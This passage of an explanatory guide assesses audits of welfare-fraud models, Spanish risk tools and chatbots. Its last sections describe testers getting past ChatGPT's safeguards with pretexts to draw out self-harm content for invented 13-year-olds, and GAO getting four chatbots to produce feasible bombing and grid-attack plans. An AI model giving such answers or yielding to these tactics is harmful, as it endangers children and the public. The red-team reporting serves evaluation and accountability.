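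P(high risk | woman, C = c) = P(high risk | man, C = c)

where C stands for all the other characteristics.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high risk in this test, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. In the real data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but treating everyone as the parent of one child raised the share of people in that group by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the over-representation therefore came from other characteristics associated with being a parent.

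The most striking figure came from invented profiles, where a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man. Lighthouse had built these profiles partly from traits it already knew would raise or lower the score, so the figure compares cases near the extremes. Some of the altered records may also describe very rare kinds of people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

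The journalists could not test whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. The records did not show who had actually broken the rules, so they could not calculate either ProPublica's measure or Northpointe's. A higher score for young people might reflect more violations, more past investigations of young people, or neither. But there is good reason to suspect the data, because age was the model's most important variable and the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

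Rotterdam evaluated the model itself and found it 50% better than random selection. About 21% of random checks had found a violation, deliberate or not, so if the city was comparing the share of investigations that found one, the model's rate would have been roughly 32%. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the result is still weak for such an intrusive system.

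The city accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It thanked the reporters, saying others could learn from the investigation, and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It had little reason to defend the model, which it had paused in 2021. The pause followed criticism from government-backed auditors, according to WIRED's story on people the model had flagged, which the Pulitzer Center republished. Some later coverage wrongly credits the 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension.

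### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for similar records in January 2023 and expected a long fight, but the city sent everything straight away and invited the reporters to a meeting. The city was proud of its model, Smart Check, which was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published in MIT Technology Review, reports that, as precautions, the developers used a type of model whose workings people can follow, limited it to 15 variables, left out gender, age and nationality, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients.

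A supporter of fraud models could blame the problems in Rotterdam on careless work, since the city had written code to check for bias and never used it. Amsterdam had taken most of the usual advice, so a failure there would be better evidence about whether such a system can be fair at all. The Amsterdam case also raises a problem of fairness for the auditor, who can end up publishing a long story about the failure of a city that shared its work and nothing about cities that refused every request.

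European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests that city staff ran on the real data, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that the city could have altered the totals, but the reporters saw no sign of it, and the totals largely agreed with internal reports. The reporters were more worried that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

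The first version of the model shows the COMPAS dispute again within one system:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

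The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose to reduce the gap in the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, but the gap in the last measure grew, as did the gap between parents and everyone else.

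Lighthouse overstates the trade-off when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A model that makes mistakes cannot satisfy all the definitions at once when base rates differ between groups, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Amsterdam's reweighting did not make the model accurate enough to avoid the trade-off.

In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the first version's pattern. Lighthouse also found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, with hardly any increase in the share that uncovered a problem. The city, however, reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias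 analysis inconclusive.

The bias results, at least, may be better described as "inconclusive." Suppose the applicants included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 8.2% of the men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference would be between 80 women and 66 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The real numbers may be more decisive. On performance, Lighthouse says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no human results from the same months to compare it with.

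The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure it didn't discriminate. The project manager had wanted another year of testing. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had thought from the start that no technical change could make scoring people this way acceptable. Most of the welfare recipients' advisory council had agreed with him, and in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end. The council could only advise the city, but in some other audits of public systems the affected groups have started the audit themselves.

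Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own tests had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged some groups more than others, in their case women and Dutch nationals. The Rotterdam audit has no figures for human decisions, so readers can't compare the system with caseworkers. This is a serious gap in any audit that might lead an authority to switch a system off, since somebody still has to choose whom to investigate.

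### Stories, methods and data

All three audits appeared as stories for general readers, with the technical work published separately. *Machine Bias* opens with an 18-year-old arrested over a child's bicycle and scooter, and links to documents, a methodology and the data. For Rotterdam, Lighthouse and WIRED produced a four-part series, and a local newspaper helped find people the model had flagged. Readers could try an interactive reconstruction of the model. Ten outside experts reviewed the design of the tests, and the results for all 315 variables are online.

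Privacy law affects how much of an audit outsiders can check. ProPublica could publish defendants' histories because Florida treats them as public records. Lighthouse could publish its Rotterdam code and results but not the training data, and in Amsterdam it had only totals to publish. An outsider would have much more trouble finding an error like the one in ProPublica's cut-off dates in either Dutch audit.

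Most people repeat the news story, and its details can change in the retelling. Feathers (2023) wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that Rotterdam had used its algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. The model actually ranked tens of thousands of people and selected about 1,000 a year for investigation, and only some of those investigated lost money.

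Amsterdam's spokesperson sent further comments after publication, and the story now includes them. In one, the spokesperson confirmed that the city had never checked whether its model treated parents differently. Lighthouse had found through its own testing that it did. This is a good argument for letting outsiders choose some of the tests, even when an authority has already run many of its own.

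### Records requests in 2026

Reporters in Spain have more legal support than they did when Lighthouse began. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish newsroom and campaign group, asked for the source code of BOSCO, a government program that decides who qualifies for a social voucher. Spain's transparency council refused, citing intellectual property and personal data, according to the free software organisation FSFE (2026). In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code, holding that neither intellectual property nor national security is an absolute bar to disclosure (Civio, 2025).

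Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says that in 2019 the group found errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from getting help, and that the full code would let it look for more. Code is enough to find such errors if a program only applies written rules, but for a model that learns from past cases, as in Rotterdam, auditors also need the trained model and preferably the data. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that in August Civio was preparing new requests for algorithms used in social security and public employment services, and planned to cite the judgment.

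Basic figures are still hard to get in Britain. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a member of parliament, asked how many benefit claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as race and sex. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the welfare department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But an auditor would need figures like those Spencer requested, for reviews as well as fraud cases, to calculate any of the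 error rates that ProPublica and Northpointe argued about.

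## Eticas and audits proposed by staff, partners and communities

Lighthouse Reports chose Rotterdam because the city would share its code. The Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that has audited several Spanish systems, more often starts with a concern about a system and then looks for whatever evidence it can get. It groups its projects into two programmes by who proposed them.

According to Eticas' *Public-Interest Audits*, staff or partners start a public-interest audit because they think an issue deserves attention quickly, or because it fits their wider research. It doesn't need a request from the people a system affects, whereas a community-led audit is meant to answer one. Eticas' *Community-Led AI Audits* lists seven community-led audits, on subjects including prisoners' risk scores, welfare in Serbia and TikTok's treatment of migrants.

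Anyone can suggest a system for Eticas to audit by getting in touch through its public-interest page. *Collaborate with us* (2025), Eticas' invitation to community groups, asks them for two or three meetings at the start and perhaps some help finding data, but no technical knowledge. In return, the groups get reports, presentations or teaching material designed to fit their aims. This tailored material is useful to campaigners, but it gives the auditor's partner a stake in the result.

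*Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, divides an audit into nine steps, from choosing a system to recommending changes. When choosing a system, the auditor and the community consider how many people it affects and how badly, what access they can get, what harms they suspect, and who does what with the system. Either side may approach the other first, so an audit can count as community-led even when the auditor had the idea, as happened with VioGén.

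### How the VioGén audit began

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. It dates from 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence, an officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up their weights and assigns her case one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines her police protection. Officers can raise it but can't lower it. According to a 2014 study, they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases.

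Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) recounts how staff began looking into the system in 2017. A year later they asked the Interior Ministry for information and a meeting, which they got only after a member of Congress helped. Eticas offered to audit VioGén from the inside, confidentially and free of charge. Officials liked the idea but never acted on it, and Eticas never got the data the developers used to build and validate the system.

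In 2021 Eticas went ahead without the ministry and carried out what it calls an adversarial audit, which took seven months. Its partner was the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of more than 27,000 survivors of domestic violence.

### What survivors could report

An expert in gender violence conducted phone interviews with 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021. Seven specialist lawyers completed an online survey, and two representatives of Ana Bella also gave interviews.

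More than 80% of the 31 women described problems with the questionnaire. Officers fill it in when a woman makes her report, often straight after an attack. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and ended up in hospital. Another waited at the station for 12 hours, until the shift changed, because the first officer had called her a liar. Eleven had never been told their risk level. Fifteen women viewed the whole experience negatively, ten had mixed views and six viewed it positively.

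These interviews are the best part of the audit. An auditor with the complete source code could see how the system turns 35 answers into a score, but could not tell that some of those answers came from a woman too shocked to follow the questions.

The percentages are much weaker evidence. Eticas recruited the women through a campaigning organisation, whose members may have had worse experiences than most. All of them had also managed to report the violence, so their answers are limited evidence of why other women don't. Eticas states that its sample is not representative and that its findings cannot be generalised. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the short version on Eticas' website, leaves out these caveats and wrongly gives 35% as the share of women who know their risk score. In the report, 35% is the share who were not told it.

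### Reconstructing the system from a record of deaths

For the statistics, Eticas used a public record of women killed by partners or former partners, published by the council that governs Spain's judges. Between 2009 and 2019, in the regions that use VioGén, 126 of the women killed had previously reported the man to the police. Eticas treated a case as caught if the woman had a protection order and as missed if she had none. It then calculated recall, the share of real cases that a system catches:

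recall = caught / (caught + missed) = 55 / (55 + 71) = 43.7%

| Women killed after reporting | Protection order | No protection order | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | 71 | 43.7% |
| Spanish | 34 | 46 | 42.5% |
| Not Spanish | 21 | 25 | 45.7% |
| With children | 48 | 52 | 48.0% |
| Without children | 6 | 15 | 28.6% |

Eticas concludes from the last two rows that VioGén systematically gave lower risk scores to women without children. But the record shows only whether a woman had a protection order, which a judge decides, and contains no risk scores. Eticas acknowledges in its methods that the data include the judge's decision, but leaves this out of its findings.

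The gap is also less certain than Eticas's figure of 44% suggests. That figure is the 19-point difference between the two groups divided by the overall recall. Only 21 of the women had no children, and a difference this large would arise by chance at least one time in ten. Eticas also compared four other characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would show a large gap by chance.

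A record of deaths leaves out every woman whom protection saved. If protection orders prevented half the killings that would otherwise have happened, the 55 protected women who died would be half of the 110 whom the authorities had rightly protected, and the true recall would be 110 out of 181, or 61%. Nobody can calculate the real recall from this record. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate either, because the record includes no women who were never in danger.

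Eticas also meant the analysis to check VioGén's newer homicide scale, which, according to the developers, catches 84% of cases. Police only started using that scale in 2019, so nearly all the deaths in the data happened before then.

About 73% of the women killed had never reported the man who killed them, so VioGén, which can only assess women who go to the police, had never assessed them. A more accurate score would therefore not have prevented most of these killings.

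A 2017 publication by the system's developers lists the resources available for protection among the criteria for setting the thresholds between risk levels. A woman told that her risk is "low" would probably not guess that police budgets could have influenced the rating. Eticas goes further and claims that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as there are resources to handle. However, the thresholds Eticas reproduces are fixed numbers of points, and the share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from 5.8% in 2015 to 12.9% in 2021. There doesn't seem to be a strict quota, then, though police resources may also have grown.

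The report includes the ministry's earlier refusals but no reply to the findings. Eticas recommended more specialist officers, along with legal and psychological support for women before they answer the questionnaire. Both recommendations rest on the interviews rather than the disputed statistics.

### A second opinion on RisCanvi

Readers can check Eticas' audit of RisCanvi against one by a firm that had internal data. Catalonia has used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and judges see its conclusions when they consider parole. An official at the Catalan justice department told AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, that the system had no external audit in its first eleven years (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

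Eticas worked with Irídia, a prisoners' rights group, which identified relevant prisoners, prison staff and other professionals, won their trust and interviewed them. Eticas then compared RisCanvi's risk factors with data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, which it said was the only public data set. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* concludes that the tool does not meet the required standards of reliability and fairness. It also reports that prisoners often do not know about the tool and that staff change its result in fewer than 5% of cases.

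Five months before Eticas' report, Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (January 2024) examined the tool using the justice department's own records. RisCanvi ranked pairs of prisoners correctly 57% to 85% of the time, depending on the type of risk. For general reoffending, the figure was 65% to 68%, close to that of COMPAS. The full version of the tool rated only 19% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend as high risk, because its thresholds keep false alarms low.

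Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but the shorter screening version underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and prisoners under 30. This verdict on fairness is much milder than Eticas', and Dribia had better data for judging it. Dribia's inside audit was, if anything, harsher than Eticas' on opacity. The software had no documentation, and any question about it had to go to one consultant at an outside supplier. Eticas could not have discovered this from public data. Prisoners were also unaware of the tool, which Dribia's statistics could not show.

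The department did not reply to Euronews in time for its story on the Eticas audit, but Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist whose university team developed RisCanvi, did respond. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) quotes him as saying that the tool reduces mistakes about whom to release. He also objected that it had changed substantially since 2015, the year of Eticas' data, much as Amazon had complained about tests of an old version of Rekognition. This is a fair objection to the audit's statistics, but if 2015 was the only year with public data, the department was in the best position to fix the problem by releasing newer data.

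### Partners with a case to win

Eticas audited the ride-hailing apps Uber, Cabify and Bolt in partnership with Taxi Project 2.0, which Brave New Europe describes as a think-tank for taxi workers, and with an observatory that studies the platform economy from the workers' side. Taxi drivers know the trade well, but they compete with the audited companies. Vink (2023), in *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms*, describes the audit as research to prepare a legal complaint. Taxi Project later appears as a complainant in a file on the three companies at CNMC, Spain's competition authority.

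Vink wrote that the price patterns "could be" a violation of competition law. Eticas' *(Un)Fairness in Mobility* states as fact that the platforms engage in price-fixing, and reports signs of it on five of eight trips. Similar prices alone are weak evidence of price-fixing, since rival apps responding to the same rainstorm will raise fares together. The summary also reports a correlation of 0.37 between price and income, "with higher fares in low-income areas". A positive correlation would normally mean higher fares in richer areas, but the summary doesn't explain the apparent contradiction.

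### A quick audit of period-tracking apps

The public-interest programme has produced short pieces on bias in hiring tools and on FaceNet, a face recognition system that wrongly flagged well-known people. The list of audits describes each piece in a sentence or two, with no sample size or error rate.

Eticas examined how well menstrual-tracking apps protect their users' privacy. The results appear halfway down the RisCanvi summary, apparently by mistake. According to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, staff analysed 12 apps and gave them an average of 5.5 out of 10 for respecting privacy. They found only one, WomanLog, that never sells or shares data, and named two others whose privacy policies users could not find.

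The published evidence is thin. The page has no scoring rule and no replies from the app makers. Its figure of 35% for apps that sell data is impossible with 12 apps, since four would be 33% and five 42%. Eticas seems to have relied largely on what the companies say about their data, and an app may send out more than the company discloses in its policy. Eticas acknowledges on the page that the study was brief and left much to investigate. The study is a reasonable warning to check an app's privacy policy, but its marks are not a sound basis for choosing between two apps.

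### What tips and partnerships miss

Affected groups can supply evidence that an auditor would struggle to get alone. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe an audit of Azul, a tool from the insurer Zurich that scans a person's face to estimate age, smoking and body mass for a life insurance quote. People with Down syndrome agreed to take part because they trusted Cedown Jerez, a local support organisation. For a study of ride-hailing in Roma neighbourhoods, a Roma organisation provided a map of settlements missing from official records. People in Europe can also demand their own records from a company under data protection law and pass them to the auditor.

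But people can only report a system they know about. In the RisCanvi audit, the prisoners the tool affected were the least aware that it existed. This is a strong reason to let staff start some audits themselves, as they did with VioGén. It also suggests that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a system works well.

How Eticas chooses systems matters because it can audit so few. Eticas' *Latest News* describes a 2026 guide based on six community-led cases from nearly a decade of work. Four of the seven audits on the foundation's list concern Spain, where it has partners and knows the law. If 1,000 public systems were in use and 50 did serious harm, an auditor with good tips might examine seven and find serious harm in all of them. Those audits would be well chosen, but their results would look the same if 500 systems were harmful. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues list access among their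 criteria for choosing a system, so an operator that discloses nothing may not be audited at all. They don't discuss how this affects what the audits show about deployed systems overall.

Eticas' interests may also affect what it audits and recommends. The foundation is registered as a charity in the United States, but a business shares its name. A press notice on the foundation's web page for the VioGén audit, *The External Audit of the VioGen System*, credits the report to Eticas Consulting, an algorithmic auditing company. mySociety (2025), a British civic technology charity, describes its partner in an EU-funded auditing project as the "Spanish company Eticas.ai". Gemma Galdon-Clavell founded Eticas and is the first author of the foundation's guide to its method. Desmarais's story describes her as chief executive of the auditing company.

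The VioGén report mentions Eticas's five years of paid internal audits for public and private clients. It also argues that the law should require independent audits of systems like VioGén, which would bring auditing firms more business. This doesn't make the argument wrong. The audit meets Birhane and colleagues' strict test for an external audit, since Eticas had no contract with the ministry. Eticas had offered the ministry a free audit with confidential results. Had the ministry accepted, Eticas would have seen far better data, but the findings might not have been published.

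## Undercover tests with simulated users

Eticas could ask survivors of domestic violence about their experiences with VioGén. But auditors can't ethically ask a suicidal 13-year-old to test a chatbot, and someone planning a bombing won't report how much help one gave. In such cases, auditors use simulated users, invented people played by a researcher or another AI model. The researcher opens an ordinary account, types what the invented person might type and records the replies. The company doesn't know about the test, so it can't give the tester better answers than other users get.

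Three organisations with different purposes published undercover tests of chatbots in the autumn of 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH) is a research and campaign group that wants to change what companies and governments do. It was called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until 2026, so both names appear in news coverage. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, rates technology to help parents decide what to let their children use. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit office of Congress and answers questions from lawmakers.

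### Harmful answers to a child's account

Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes how CCDH ran the test behind its November 2026 report, *Safety Not Found*. From 13 to 16 October, researchers used four ChatGPT accounts, one each for the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. Each account belonged to an invented 13-year-old and was linked to a parent's account. Using the free version, the researchers asked the same 30 questions from every account, each in a new conversation. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

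The auditors judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. Some of the 49 included a crisis hotline but also gave information that a child could use to hurt themselves.

The researchers then returned to the 71 answers they had judged safe and kept asking for up to 20 minutes each, often giving an innocent reason. Another 49 tests ended in a harmful answer, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. OpenAI paused the Irish teenager's account partway through this round. CCDH counted the tests it couldn't finish on that account as safe, so the pause can only have lowered the total.

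In Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), a rewrite of CCDH's press release, the share of harmful responses "doubled to 82%". That is a mistake, because 82% is the share of tests that produced a harmful answer at some point, and a 20-minute conversation can contain many answers. Suppose each follow-up conversation had ten answers, and each answer had an 11% chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful answer would be:

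1 − 0.89¹⁰ = 69%

CCDH's result was 49 out of 71, also 69%. So a chatbot that gives a harmful answer about one time in nine under pressure could fail most of these tests.

CCDH had run a similar test the year before for *Fake Friend* (2025), in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds called Bridget, Sophie and Brad, whose conversations covered self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Each talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours, using 20 prepared prompts. The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times, according to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful.

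The 1,200 responses answer only 60 different questions, each sent 20 times, so they provide less evidence than they seem to. The repetition shows how consistently the model handles each question, but doesn't make the questions more typical of what teenagers ask.

Using the API is a bigger problem, since children don't talk to ChatGPT that way. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) later found ChatGPT's app safer than its API in a similar audit, but the app often served a different model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether its extra protections made the difference. Either way, 53% is a poor estimate of what a teenager using the app in 2025 would have seen. The change from 53% to 41% isn't evidence of improvement either, because the questions and the way of accessing the model differed.

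According to MyNorthwest's *Tech Talk*, a Seattle radio newsroom repeated some of the tests behind the 2025 findings and got some of the same results. CCDH had reported that 47% of the harmful responses contained follow-up suggestions, some of which encouraged the user to go further into a harmful topic. Education Week (2025) changed this detail, reporting that all of the 47% encouraged further harmful behaviour.

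OpenAI replied in 2025 that it was working on ChatGPT's ability to recognise emotional distress, but did not directly address the findings, according to MarketBeat. In 2026 it said it was reviewing the new results and objected that CCDH does not apply its method consistently across AI products. This is a fair complaint if a parent wants to know whether another chatbot would be safer, but it doesn't affect the finding, because an answer can be dangerous to a 13-year-old whether or not a competitor would have given the same one.

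CCDH also tested how OpenAI responds to complaints. Its researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through the form OpenAI provides for users in the European Union. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*.

### Two tests of the parental alert

Since September 2025 OpenAI has let parents link their account to their child's and get an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger. Software looks for warning signs, and then a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact the parent.

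CCDH linked each pair of accounts at least a day before testing. In Britain and Ireland, the parent account received an alert within 15 minutes of the researchers first mentioning self-harm or suicide. The American and Canadian parent accounts received no alerts, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. No parent account received an alert about eating disorders, even though CCDH judged half of the first answers on that subject harmful.

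CCDH claimed in its press release that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is true only if each conversation counts as a case, since the parents received three alerts over 120 tests. If each family counts as a case, the alert worked in two out of four. Counting families seems fairer, because a parent who has had one warning already knows to check on their child.

Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had examined the same alerts a few weeks earlier. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, its staff linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and played four teenagers in crisis. No parent account received an alert, although every conversation included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and the longest lasted an hour.

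The institute did get four alerts from two accounts it had used for weeks of other tests. Of the two alerts on the older account, one arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious any one conversation is.

OpenAI saw a draft before publication and offered another explanation, that alerts work only after two accounts have been linked for about three hours. It then added this to a help page. The institute checked its records, found that only some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, and stood by its conclusion. The right of reply was useful even though the two sides still disagreed, because parents can now read about a delay they had no way of knowing about.

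CCDH's later results are hard to reconcile with the institute's explanation, because its British and Irish accounts triggered alerts within minutes, without weeks of troubled conversations beforehand. Location may matter, since the institute tested only from the San Francisco area and CCDH's American parent got no alert either. But with one account per country, CCDH can't tell whether the difference was due to country or chance, and neither group can see which conversations reached a reviewer. For now, American parents have little reason to rely on the alert the first time their child is in crisis.

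### How 4,000 prompts became one rating

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools that ChatGPT switches on for accounts known or suspected to belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute welcomed the idea the same day in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but noted that it had not yet tested the product and had found gaps in the earlier parental controls.

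The institute had, by chance, just finished testing ordinary ChatGPT on teenage accounts when OpenAI launched the new mode. It then ran the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all, to see what the new mode had changed. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, in which case the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

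The most important set had 390 prompts about mental health. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists picked out 201 that called for a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing the answers. The results on 13-year-olds' accounts were:

| Answers that included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
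| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute counts an answer as a miss if it has nothing from the first three rows, which gives ChatGPT a miss rate of 26% after the launch. Accepting advice to talk to a trusted adult as well would lower that rate to 6% at most. The institute has good reason not to accept it, because one of its invented teenagers lives with an abusive father.

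The drop from 77% to 74% is about six answers out of 201, too few to show that the new mode made things worse. The fall in hotline referrals, about 20 answers, is more convincing, but it was uneven. Referrals fell from 63% to 3% of answers about depression and rose from 4% to 58% of answers about drugs.

The institute uses results like these to rate a product's risk under each of eight principles, on a five-level scale from minimal to unacceptable. The safety principle includes five "Red Lines", severe harms such as suicide and disordered eating. For each Red Line, a product has to offer help on at least 95% of the prompts that warrant it, and falling short on any one makes the rating for the whole principle unacceptable. ChatGPT fell short on three. It offered some resource on 88% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm and 83% of those about eating disorders, so it would have failed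 even with a threshold of 90%.

The institute bases the overall rating on how severe and how likely each harm would be, rather than on an average of the scores. It rated ChatGPT unacceptable overall, although the individual scores, which were unacceptable on two principles, high risk on four and moderate risk on two, would average out at high. This approach is reasonable because good scores on some principles don't make a serious risk on another acceptable. CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health* describes an earlier "unacceptable" rating as meaning that harm is too likely and its consequences too serious.

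The drawback is that very different products can get the same label. A chatbot that names a hotline in 94% of suicidal conversations would score no better on safety than one that encourages suicide. ChatGPT is much closer to the first. The institute found that it did not generally provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and it reliably refused sexual role-play.

That is hard to reconcile with the results from CCDH, which judged 41% of first answers harmful on similar accounts within weeks. CCDH's questions may have asked for dangerous information more directly, while many of the institute's prompts described symptoms. CCDH also used only free accounts, and it may define harm differently. The institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. The quickest way to settle the matter would be for each group to score the other's transcripts.

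Some of the other problems the institute found were less serious but happened nearly every time. With Study mode switched off, ChatGPT completed all 80 homework assignments, usually after a reminder that the tutoring mode existed. Testers also spent a week on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age but never turned on the protections for teenagers.

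Common Sense Media's ratings of ChatGPT worsened as its tests grew tougher. It rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" in August 2025, as noted in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, and high risk that October. In November 2025, it separately rated ChatGPT unacceptable for mental health support, and in October 2026 it lowered the overall rating to unacceptable. The institute warns against reading the last two assessments as a measure of how the product changed.

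News outlets led with the verdict. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the chatbot had failed in five key areas, and *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that its guardrails were not working as promised. Common Sense Media had earlier joined OpenAI in backing a California measure that would require independent child-safety audits of AI systems. The result suggests that this alliance did not soften the rating.

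### One test for each chatbot

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to examine the malicious use of AI, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It identified the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026 from usage statistics (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). It then randomly assigned two of them to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

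GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, completed in October and released on 18 November 2026, reports that investigators tested four chatbots once each and that each produced feasible plans in under 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. These checks provide stronger evidence of danger than a researcher's judgement that an answer looks harmful.

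GAO concedes that the information was not new. It was concerned because the chatbots assembled that information into a plan within hours, work that might otherwise take weeks or months. To measure how much time a chatbot saves, GAO would need a second team to plan the same attacks without one.

A single test reveals little about any one chatbot, since even a chatbot that gives in to a team like this only 5% of the time could do so on the first try. The four results together are much more informative. If all four chatbots had the same chance p of giving in, the chance of four successes in a row would be p⁴, which is 5% when p is 0.47. A success rate well below one half is therefore hard to reconcile with these results, at least for skilled investigators who have most of a day to work.

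GAO named the four products but didn't say which product produced which plan. It labelled the results A to D, removed details that might help an attacker, and shared findings with the companies when they asked. Gender Shades named companies so that customers and rivals could compare them, but GAO tested each product once and used two different tasks, so a ranking would have meant very little. The companies told GAO that they keep testing their systems and had strengthened their safeguards since the spring.

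### Whether the safeguards "failed"

GAO wrote that its prompts "triggered the platforms' safeguards" and that it was able to "circumvent" them. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said more bluntly in person that the safeguards had "failed" in a single test of each company, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 outlets.

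Reporters split in the same way. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, wrote that investigators "could bypass safeguards", which is close to GAO's own wording. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, wrote that the guardrails failed to prevent the plans. Raw Story (2026) also reported a failure in its headline, *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail*.

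Each version is defensible, depending on what a safeguard is for. If its only purpose is to stop users from getting an attack plan, all four failed. If it is also meant to slow people down and bring them to the company's attention, a suspended account is a partial success. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, by the company's own count. A tester sees the refusals but can't tell whether anyone at the company is considering calling the police.

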